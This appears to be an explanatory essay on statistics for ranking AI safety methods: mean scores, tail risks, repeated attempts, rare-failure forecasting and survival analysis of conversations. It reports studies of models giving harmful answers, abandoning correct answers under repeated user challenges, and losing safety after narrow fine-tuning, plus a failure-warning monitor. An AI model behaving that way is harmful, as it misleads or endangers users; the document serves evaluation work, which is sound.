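Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object to log-odds because the Bradley–Terry formula requires an infinite gap in reward when one answer always beats another. A small sample can easily produce such a record by chance, since an answer that people prefer 80% of the time will win five comparisons out of five about a third of the time. In practice, researchers restrain reward models from giving extreme scores. This helps training, but it makes the largest gaps in reward, the ones that put X ahead, depend partly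 on the strength of the restraint. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose training on the probability of winning instead, which amounts to using the ordinary win rate.

A defender of mean scores can accept this objection, because it applies to inferring the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum also reject that inference, and instead ask people directly how large the improvement is. As part of their evidence against the inference, they note that the stated amounts cluster more tightly than the bell-shaped curve they associate with Bradley–Terry. This evidence seems weak to the extent that Bradley–Terry describes errors in repeated choices between the same two answers, because such a model doesn't limit how much the pairs in a dataset differ in value. They make a better argument when they compare a spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice.

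### Rare failures and the range of the scale

A mean reflects rare failures only as far as its scale allows. For example, Levtsov and Ustalov took the outputs of six systems that rewrote 488 texts to reverse their emotional tone. They attached long random strings to 5% of some systems' outputs, about 24 per system, and then evaluated the damaged copies against the originals.

Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn an output into a reference text, so lower is better. A system called MICE averaged 230, second among the six undamaged systems. A copy of MICE, with about 24 of its 488 outputs damaged by random strings, averaged 384, worse than every undamaged system, the worst of which averaged 363. Word error rate, which counts changes to words instead of characters, also moved the damaged copies down the ranking. Under Bradley–Terry, however, the damaged MICE still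 finished just ahead of LLaMA, an undamaged system that the original MICE had beaten. The random strings had probably turned the damaged outputs into losses, but they had not affected the other 464.

How strongly a mean reacts to rare failures probably depends on the range of the score. Like the paired comparisons, mean chrF hardly moved. chrF scores from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences an output shares with the reference, and its mean fell by only 0.8 to 2.0 points. Ruining 5% of the outputs can lower an average on a 100-point scale by at most 5 points. Edit distance has no upper limit, and the rise in MICE's average implies that each damaged output ended up about 3,000 edits further from its reference.

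Judges' ratings have a limited range too. On a scale from 1 to 10, suppose a method gains one point over its rival on ordinary answers and loses nine, the most it can lose, on disastrous ones. Its mean stays higher until a tenth of its answers are disasters. With the values of 0.2 and 100 used earlier, one disaster in 500 was enough to cancel the gains. A mean rating can therefore obscure rare disasters almost as much as a win rate does. Evaluators can fix this and still use means if they choose a scale that goes low enough to reflect how bad a disaster is, such as money or a large deduction for each dangerous error, with the deduction fixed before anyone sees the results.

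Levtsov and Ustalov conclude instead that overall scores "underestimate" strong models that make rare but significant errors, and they recommend either filtering out extreme cases or using several measures. But in a comparison of safety methods, filtering could remove the answers the comparison is meant to find.

### What comparisons alone can cost

If the aim is a high average benefit, researchers who collect only comparisons may miss the best method even with unlimited data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit they can lose. In their model, each person gets a benefit u between 0 and 1 from each alternative, which can be a single answer or a whole language model. People choose between alternatives x and y according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

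probability of choosing x = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β sets how closely choices follow benefits. At β = 0 everyone picks either alternative with equal probability, and at very high β everyone reliably picks the one that benefits them more.

A rule sees the choices, but not the benefits, and picks an alternative. Its distortion is the worst value, over all possible populations, of

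highest average benefit of any alternative / average benefit of the rule's pick.

A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is ever lost. If each person makes only one comparison, then with many alternatives no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The bound is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. Adding more people doesn't help, because the bound already assumes an unlimited number of them.

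The population used in the proof can be illustrated with round numbers, taking β to be 5. One person in five gets a benefit of 1 from alternative a and nothing from the others. The other four in five get nothing from a and 0.1 from every other alternative. Against any other alternative, a wins the votes of 99.3% of the minority and 37.8% of the majority, or 50.1% overall. The other alternatives tie with one another. A tiny adjustment to the size of the minority makes every pairing exactly even, so no rule can identify a from the votes. Yet the average benefit is 0.20 for a and 0.08 for each of the others, so a rule that picks another alternative reduces the average benefit by a factor of 2.5.

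The loss arises because the probability of choosing an alternative levels off as its advantage grows. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their votes only about four times as far from 50% (49 points against 12). This also explains why distortion rises with β. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that perfectly reliable choices contain no information about how strongly someone prefers the winner. People make more mistakes when the difference is small, so occasional mistakes provide some of this information.

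Gölz and colleagues apply their results to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter prompts and vote between answers from two anonymous models, and a Bradley–Terry fit to the votes ranks the models. For large β, the top model's average benefit in some populations would be about β times lower than that of another model on the list. If the site picks the two models in each comparison independently, the loss can't exceed the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 for β = 5. If it favours certain pairings, the loss may have no limit. This worries Gölz and colleagues because Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

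These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the results on ratings they had set aside. They tested a method that attains the lowest possible distortion for a population as a whole. In the group it served worst, the best single policy would have given 1.28 times as much benefit on average as this method did. Taking people's groups into account reduced that ratio to 1.08. The example suggests that comparisons can recover most of the available benefit, although rating four coffees is very different from judging a chatbot's answers.

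Using distortion also assumes that average benefit is the right goal and that benefits can be compared between people. Someone who thinks the majority should win however strongly people feel wouldn't see a lower average as a loss. The bound compares the rule's pick with the best choice given perfect knowledge of people's benefits. Real ratings don't provide that knowledge, so a mean of poor ratings could fall further short of that choice than a good rule based on comparisons.

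### Scores on different scales

Ratings are least informative when they come from different reward models. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained the same language model with the same algorithm but four different reward models. Beaver-7B gave the highest mean score during training but produced the worst final model, while Starling-7B gave the lowest and produced the best. When people compared the final models' answers with the preferred answers in a standard dataset, the model trained with Beaver-7B won 51% of comparisons and lost 25%, while the one trained with Starling-7B won 80% and lost 2%.

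A reward model's scale explains part of this. Training uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not affect it, and a high mean may reflect only an arbitrary offset in that model's scores. Accuracy also matters, and on Liu and colleagues' cleaned mixed test set, Beaver-7B gave the better answer the higher score only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

The obvious reply is to score every method with the same reward model, preferably one that none of them trained on. Training hard for a high score can raise the score without improving the answers. Liu and colleagues used a larger model, Starling-34B, whose scores agreed reasonably well with people's. Its means put the four final models in the same order as the human verdicts:

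| Reward model used in training | Mean score from Starling-34B | Human win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | −8.5 | 63% |
| Ziya-7B | −8.2 | 68% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −7.7 | 86% |
| Starling-7B | −7.5 | 89% |

So the failure came from comparing scores across reward models, and the mean worked well once the scale was the same for all.

A common scale can still produce ties, because judges tend to use only a few of its values. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had language models score each answer in a pair separately on a nine-point scale. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. With a 99-point scale, Llama's share of ties fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 20%.

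Much of the missing detail is available in the probabilities that a language model judge assigns to each possible score before it writes one. Evaluations usually keep only the most likely score (the mode), but they can instead average all the scores, weighting each by its probability (the mean). The mode and the mean can rank answers differently. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another answer a 55% chance of an 8 and a 45% chance of a 5. The second answer has the higher mode, 8 against 7, but the first has the higher mean, 7.8 against 6.65.

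Wang and colleagues tested the mean and the mode against known human preferences, using four judges, several ways of asking and two collections of answer pairs. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On RewardBench, one of the collections, when judges scored single answers without explaining themselves first, using the mean raised accuracy from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B. Even when two answers had the same mode on the nine-point scale, the answer with the higher mean was the better one about 70% of the time. Asking for an explanation before the score made the probabilities more concentrated, so using the mean helped less. It also often made the judge less accurate.

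These tests compared single answers, but the choice of statistic could also change how methods rank. If one method's answers all resembled the first answer in the example and another's all resembled the second, the second method would rank higher by mode, and testing more prompts would make that result more precise but would not correct it.

Averaging a judge's probabilities doesn't ensure that the steps on the scale are equal. Whitfill and Slocum prefer money to ratings partly because five dollars is worth five times as much as one, whereas nobody knows whether an answer rated 5 is five times as good as one rated 1.

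One method has a higher mean than another under any spacing of the scale that keeps better answers scored higher, if its share of answers at or above each possible score is never smaller than the other's and is larger for at least one score. A researcher can check this condition from the two lists of scores. In the ten-prompt example, none of the three methods meets it against either of the others, so every comparison of their means depends on how much each step on the judge's scale is worth.

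## The case for quantiles and worst cases

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that when developers limit only the average harm of a model's answers, very safe answers can offset rare but severely harmful ones. Someone who follows dangerous medical advice gains nothing from the better answers other people received. On this view, a safety comparison should rank methods by their worst answers.

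### Rare failures at scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a test usually contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a method fails on 0.1% of queries, independently each time. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 queries is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%,

and in 10,000 queries it is above 99.99%. A test of 100 queries would still show no failures about 90% of the time.

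This calculation is a good reason to run larger tests, but it isn't yet a reason to use quantiles. If each query is a random draw from the same population, the chance of at least one failure in a given number of queries depends only on the average failure rate, so the two measures rank methods in the same order. The failure rate is itself a mean, with failures counted as 1 and everything else as 0. The objection to means is stronger when the mean is of a general quality score, because rare failures barely change it.

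Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, compared methods for training a small model on a single prompt, "This man is a", with answers limited to two tokens (words or parts of words). Such short answers let them calculate the exact probability of a bad one, meaning one that contained a token from a list made up mostly of swear words. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward. The standard methods soon stopped reducing the probability of bad answers by much, but a new method, RePULSe, made bad answers far less likely.

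Standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it, which becomes rarer as training succeeds. RePULSe trains a second model to find bad answers, then makes the original model less likely to give them. The experiment is tiny, but because it uses exact probabilities, its result can't be due to luck in sampling the test answers.

An overall score can also hide common failures. On *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark of women's-health questions, the top seven models scored within 11.4 points of one another, but the share of harmful answers ranged from 12.8% to 47.5% among the leading models. One remedy is to set a separate limit on failures. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model passed only if it scored at least 80% overall and made no critical mistakes. Two of the 18 models passed, and the ban on critical mistakes didn't affect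 the result because no other model reached 80%.

### Averaging the worst answers

A low quantile shows where a method's bad answers begin, but not how bad they get. It can also change sharply when the chosen percentage changes slightly. In the ten-prompt example, where method A scores 1 on two prompts and 8 on the rest, A's 20% quantile is 1 and its 21% quantile is 8.

Conditional value at risk avoids both problems. Liu and colleagues define it in two steps. The value at risk at level α is the α-quantile of the scores, and the conditional value at risk is the average of the scores at or below it. If several scores tie at the boundary, only enough of them should count to make up the share α. In plain terms,

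conditional value at risk at α = average of the worst share α of answers.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst score. For the three methods in the ten-prompt example, it gives:

| Answers averaged | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 20% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | B, C, A |
| Worst 50% | 5.2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | B, C, A |
| Worst 90% | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 | C, B, A |
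| All | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | C, B, A |

B leads until α reaches 80%, where C ties with it. Liu and colleagues doubt that one α suits every use, and suggest small values for medical or legal advice and larger ones for casual conversation. They therefore train a single model whose caution users can adjust by choosing α.

The result also depends on whether the worst answers are selected for each prompt or across all prompts. In training, Liu and colleagues average the scores of the worst answers to each prompt, then average the results over prompts. Suppose a method always gives dangerous advice on 1% of prompts and always answers the others well. Since its answers to any one prompt are all equally good or bad, this procedure gives the ordinary mean, in which the dangerous prompts get only 1% of the weight. Averaging the worst 1% of answers across all prompts would include only the dangerous ones.

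Tail averages don't always change the conclusion. *BCPPO* (2026) reports 175 reinforcement learning training runs on simulated control tasks. The mean cost and the conditional value at risk, a tail average, changed in the same direction in some comparisons, but not often enough to make either measure redundant.

### Repeated attempts at the same prompt

Language model outputs are usually partly random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a dangerous answer the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

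Worst-of-k scoring takes k answers to each prompt, keeps the lowest score, and averages those scores over the prompts. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applies it to 60 medical cases with ten answers each, for every k from 1 to 10. The expected score falls or stays level as k rises, so results for different k aren't comparable.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, used the worst of three answers. They trained a model that reads images and text on racially stereotyping answers, then asked it unrelated questions about 250 images. A judge scored how misaligned each answer was, from 0 to 100. The worst score rose from 39.1 to 71.4 as they let the training adjust more parameters. The mean of the three answers showed the same trend, so the choice of statistic didn't affect the order here. Three answers are too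 few to reveal rare behaviour, since an answer with a 1% chance would appear in only about 3% of such sets.

For tasks that a model either completes or doesn't, a similar measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that pass^k equals p^k if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. A benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks.

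A hypothetical method X always succeeds on 60% of prompts and never on the rest, while a second method, Y, succeeds 75% of the time on every prompt.

| Attempts (k) | pass^k for X | pass^k for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 56% |
| 4 | 60% | 32% |
| 8 | 60% | 10% |

Y leads on one attempt, but X leads from k = 2 when all k attempts must succeed. Pass@k instead measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. At k = 8, it is still 60% for X but almost 100% for Y.

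X leads Y on pass^k because its failures all fall on the same prompts, even though it fails on 40% of all attempts and Y on only 25%. Whether this lead makes X safer depends on the consequences of a failure. A business that needs the same job done correctly every day may prefer X, since it can give the jobs X fails at to people. If every failure harms someone, Y is better because it fails less often.

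*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal of this kind among real models. It tested 18 models on 507 customer-service and office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts per task. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.4% of single attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 58.3%, but on pass^20 GPT-6 Astra led by 46.9% to 30.6%. The 95% intervals don't overlap on pass^20 and barely touch on single attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. GPT-6 Astra completed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts, against 128 for GPT-5.4, but it also failed every attempt on 147 tasks, against 45 for GPT-5.4.

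GPT-6 Astra's advantage didn't carry over to *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), where it led Gemini 3.8 Flash 44% to 28% on one attempt but trailed 13% to 18% on pass^8. The two benchmarks show that pass^k can reverse a ranking, but they compare finished models from different companies, so they don't show how often this happens with alignment methods applied to the same base model.

The way researchers estimate pass^k matters when attempts are few. Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the power k. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts then contributes 36% to pass^20. The usual alternative counts the sets of k recorded attempts that contain only successes:

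pass^k for one task = (sets of k from its successes) / (sets of k from all its attempts).

Under this formula the same task contributes nothing to pass^20. GPT-6 Astra would still lead, by 46% to 25%, so the reversal doesn't depend on the formula.

With fewer attempts, the gap can be large. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts. The set-counting formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, while 0.8^8 is about 17%. The formula is correct on average if the attempts are independent, but with ten attempts it can return only 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100% for a task. A stable result therefore requires many tasks or many more attempts.

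### The highest median and the worst answer

A model can be the best on a typical prompt and the worst on its hardest one. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli et al., 2026) tested four models on 31 prompts that native speakers wrote about Saudi dialect and culture. Human scorers awarded points for each part of the correct answer and deducted them for errors, so a misleading answer could score below zero.

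| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1% | 58.3% | 22.7 | −21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6% | 61.5% | 33.7 | −44.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7% | 54.2% | 16.6 | −6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 55.2% | 29.2 | −24.2% |

Kimi K3 has the highest mean. GPT-5.6 has the highest median, but also the widest spread and the worst single answer. Gemini 3.7 has the lowest median, but its worst answer is better than any other model's worst answer. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues conclude that someone who can't tolerate occasional severe failures may prefer the more consistent model even if its mean is lower.

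Each model answered each prompt only once, so GPT-5.6's rank by worst answer depends on a single response, but averaging each model's two worst scores gives the same order. The differences among the top three means are much less certain, because the means have standard errors of about three to six points. Weighting prompts by their available points moves GPT-5.6 ahead of Kimi K3, 54.3% to 52.9%, although Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues describe the ranking as unchanged.

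### Forecasting failures that a test didn't find

The worst answer to 31 prompts is a poor guide to the worst answer to a million. Jones and colleagues try to address this by estimating, for each test query, the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has such a probability, and the largest probabilities in a small test help predict the larger ones that would appear among more queries.

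Their method converts each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries. They justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and the line follows if the shape is the one called Gumbel.

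To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four versions of Claude, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

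Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

A different experiment by Jones and colleagues is more informative about ranking methods. They used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing harmful queries on a fixed computing budget, where one model needed more compute per query than the other. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the more common winner would have been right in 54%. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Forecasts this accurate might distinguish two alignment methods with vastly different tail risks,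 but would help little when the risks are similar.

The method also assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, which may not hold when attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to billions requires at least six.

### Measuring the tail directly

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 samples per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. The paper reports that the order of the two models changed after about 1,000 samples.

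They also reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

The weights correct for the altered model's greater tendency to cause harm. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

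Without such a method, ruling out rare failures requires a very large test. If a model's true failure rate is p, it passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. A test of 1,000 answers with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, and at that rate another 1,000 answers would include at least one failure 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million answers without a failure. The usual standard error formula doesn't help, because it gives zero when there are no failures, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns.

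Even failure rates of several percent can be too noisy to rank models reliably. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same safety test twice on four models. The models gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe answers out of 200 in one run, and their order was different in the other. The settings were meant to make the answers repeatable, but tiny differences in computer arithmetic probably changed them.

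Larger samples reduce this noise but can magnify the effect of the judge's errors. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to some question, but the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000. After 10,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that the judge has flagged the question at least once. So few errors would hardly change a mean, but they can greatly change a count of questions with at least one failure. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes. If it raises more false alarms about one model's style than another's, the gap between 74.0% and 63.9% could be partly due to those errors.

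The definition of failure can also change the size of the gap between models. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 90 prompts. Gemma 3N failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful answers counted as failures. The ratio rose to 11.4 when other failures to refuse also counted, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish counted as well. Gemma did worse under all three definitions.

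Tail estimates also depend on the choice of prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful questions without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question, Qwen's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from zero to 14%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates of extreme resource use by 12 models varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts. A ranking based on tail estimates from one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

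### Discarding both tails

Researchers who want a stable ranking from little data sometimes remove the extremes instead. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends it for comparing training algorithms over a few runs. A few extreme runs can't dominate it, and it gives much narrower confidence intervals than the median, so researchers need fewer runs to detect an improvement.

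In the ten-prompt example, the interquartile mean is 8.0 for A, 7.2 for C and 7.0 for B. A comes first because the interquartile mean discards both of its disasters. *SUN* (2026) reports a similar effect for programs learning to explore mazes. One version ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median coverage (how much it explored). The interquartile mean ranked it higher because it excluded the runs in which that version collapsed.

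Dropping the extremes can make sense when they are failed training runs. A developer can discard a bad run and release a better one, but can't take back a dangerous answer that a user has already followed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the interquartile mean as a robust summary when runs are few, but tells readers to also report worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks.

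## The case for time-to-failure measures

Small risks add up over a long conversation. Suppose method A fails on 1% of turns and method B on 3%, independently each time. By turn 300, 95% of conversations with method A contain a failure, as do nearly all of those with method B. Judged by the share of conversations with a failure, both methods look bad and almost equal. But the first failure comes at turn 100 on average with method A and at turn 33 with method B, so A lasts about three times as long.

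Time-to-failure measures record when each run first fails as well as whether it does. Pass^k and worst-of-k scores also allow for repeated chances to fail, but they ignore the order of the attempts, which can matter in practice. For example, a developer who learns that a model's failures all come after its seventh answer can end conversations there. An overall failure rate would not show this pattern. In tests of resistance to misuse, time to first failure can also distinguish between models that all fail eventually.

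### Survival curves and unfinished runs

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, set out the basic quantities for conversations. Let T be the turn on which a conversation first fails. Then

survival S(t) = probability that T is later than t,

hazard h(t) = probability that T equals t, given no failure before t.

A conversation survives to turn t by getting past every turn up to t, so

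S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The survival curve plots S(t) against t. If the hazard is 10% on every turn, S(t) is 90% after one turn and 73% after three.

Some runs end before any failure because the user leaves, the agent uses up its budget or the test reaches its last turn. Statisticians call these runs censored. The failure would have come after the last observed turn, but how much later is unknown.

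Suppose ten conversations begin. Two fail at turn 2, four end without a failure after turn 3, and two of the remaining four fail at turn 5. Counting the unfinished conversations as successes puts survival at turn 5 at 60%, while throwing them out puts it at 33%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate instead uses each run for as long as it lasted. At each turn it takes

1 − (failures on this turn / runs that reached this turn without failing),

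and multiplies the results together. Here that gives 8/10 × 2/4 = 40%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival assumes that runs that ended early faced the same later risks as those that continued. If users tend to leave when a conversation starts to go wrong, the estimate is too high. With agent tasks, a finished task can no longer fail. If researchers treat finished tasks as censored, Kaplan–Meier estimates how often they would have failed had they gone on, which is rarely what anyone wants to know. For agent tasks, a plain count of those that failed by each turn is better.

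To rank methods, researchers still have to reduce each curve to a number. Median survival is the first turn by which at least half the runs have failed. Mean failure-free time up to a horizon H is the average number of turns a run completes before its first failure, counting only turns 1 through H, and it equals S(1) + S(2) + … + S(H). The hazard ratio divides one method's hazard by another's.

### Two curves that cross

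Suppose researchers test two new methods, P and Q, in many ten-turn conversations. Under P, 30% of conversations fail at turn 1 and none fail later. Under Q, 60% fail at turn 8 and none fail at other turns. P's survival curve drops to 70% at turn 1 and stays there. Q's stays at 100% through turn 7, then falls to 40% at turn 8, crossing P's.

| Statistic | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure at turn 1 | 30% | 0% | Q |
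| Failure by turn 10 | 30% | 60% | P |
| Median survival | beyond turn 10 | turn 8 | P |
| Mean clean turns out of 10 | 7.0 | 8.2 | Q |

Q scores 100% on seven turns and 40% on three, for a mean of 82%. Its mean is higher than P's because even Q's failed conversations contain seven clean turns, while P's failed conversations contain none.

Whether those seven turns should count depends on how the model is used. Someone asking a chatbot a series of separate questions gets seven good answers before the bad one. An agent that has to complete ten steps to book a trip may deliver nothing if it fails at step 8, and by then it may have spent the user's money. P would complete 70% of such tasks and Q only 40%. An early failure also leaves less work to redo, if somebody notices it.

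The ranking also depends on the horizon. In a test that stopped at turn 7, Q would have a perfect record. In a 20-turn test with no further failures, P's mean would be 14.0 clean turns and Q's 12.2, so P would lead on the mean as well. The two means are equal at a horizon of 14 turns. A researcher who reports a mean failure-free time without explaining the choice of horizon omits part of the reason for the ranking.

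A hazard ratio doesn't settle the comparison, because its usual interpretation assumes proportional hazards, meaning that one method's hazard is the same multiple of the other's on every turn. If that holds, the method with the lower hazard is ahead throughout and the curves never cross. The example violates this assumption, since Q's hazard is zero at turn 1, where P's is 30%, and 60% at turn 8, where P's is zero.

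Software will return a single hazard ratio even though the methods' relative risk changes between turns. The standard method, Cox regression, compares the runs that fail on each turn with all those that could still have failed. Given equal numbers of conversations under P and Q, it estimates Q's hazard at about 1.6 to 2 times P's, depending on how it handles failures that fall on the same turn. Q is safer at turn 1 and riskier only at turn 8, but a reader would take this ratio to mean that Q is riskier throughout. The ratio averages over turns that favor different methods, so it depends on which turns the test includes. Stopping the test at turn 7 would change it to zero.

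### Models under repeated challenge

Li and colleagues applied survival analysis to conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer. Their data covered nine language models and 700 questions from 39 subjects, for a total of 36,951 turns. After a correct first answer, the user sent up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" They counted the first wrong answer as the failure and censored conversations that were still correct after all eight challenges.

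They then fitted six main survival models and compared high-risk with low-risk conversations. Median survival was 4.1 to 4.6 rounds in the high-risk group and about eight rounds or more in the low-risk group, where the horizon cut off the measurement. The hazard ratio between the groups ranged from 1.87 with a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, to 2.67 with a Cox model in which the effect of topic changes could differ by language model.

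The apparent size of the gap varied a good deal with the choice of survival model, but the same group failed sooner in all six fits. The ratios compare kinds of conversation, not language models, so we can't tell from them whether a ranking of alignment methods would be as stable.

Li and colleagues measured how far each user message moved in meaning from the one before, which they call drift, and found that its effect on the hazard changed from round to round. The clearest departure from proportional hazards was in the terms that let the effect of drift differ between language models (p = 0.003). Li and colleagues therefore treat their Cox hazard ratios as average effects and rely more on accelerated failure time models, in which a risk factor lengthens or shortens the time to failure.

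Even the ranking of the survival models depended on the statistic. The more flexible Cox model was better than the random survival forest at predicting which conversations would fail sooner, with a score of 0.868 against 0.845 (0.5 is chance). But its predicted probabilities were much less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.343 against 0.190.

Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change between messages raised the risk of failure, but a large total amount of drift went with a lower risk. They suggest that models adapt as a conversation goes on. Selection could produce the same pattern, so the finding needs a more cautious reading than they give it. Suppose half of all conversations have a 50% chance of failing on each turn and the other half never fail. The overall hazard is 25% at turn 1, 17% at turn 2 and 10% at turn 3. It falls because the fragile conversations drop out, not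 because any conversation becomes safer. Conversations that last longer also have more time to accumulate drift, so high total drift could go with lower risk even if models don't adapt.

The timing data were useful for warning of failures. On 140 held-out conversations, a monitor based on an accelerated failure time model raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of those that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also raised one in 19% of those that never failed. A simpler monitor that watched only for drift did worse, with alarms before 62% of failures and in 32% of the conversations that never failed. A method whose failures come with two turns' notice may be safer to deploy than one that fails slightly less often without warning, but a failure rate doesn't measure how much warning there is.

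### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

For agent tasks, the best-known measure of this general kind is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, then

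probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

The number h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR records whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong, so this curve isn't an estimate of a survival curve, although it looks like one. An agent that goes wrong in the first minute of a task counts the same as one that goes wrong in the last. Task length is also measured by how long a person takes, not how long the agent takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

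In late 2025, the ranking of two leading models by time horizon depended on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, against 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80%, Claude's horizon was shorter, at 27 minutes against 32. The curves implied by these figures cross at tasks of about 46 minutes, where both models succeed about 75% of the time. Anyone who needed a higher success rate than that would have preferred GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, despite its shorter 50% horizon.

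The reversal may well be noise. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon, 75 to 350 minutes, includes the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the gap at 80% was only five minutes.

The difference between the 50% and 80% rankings also depends on fitting each model with its own slope. When METR (2026) compared ways of fitting the data, a single slope shared by all models gave the best predictions on tasks left out of the fit. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so both horizons rank the models in the same order.

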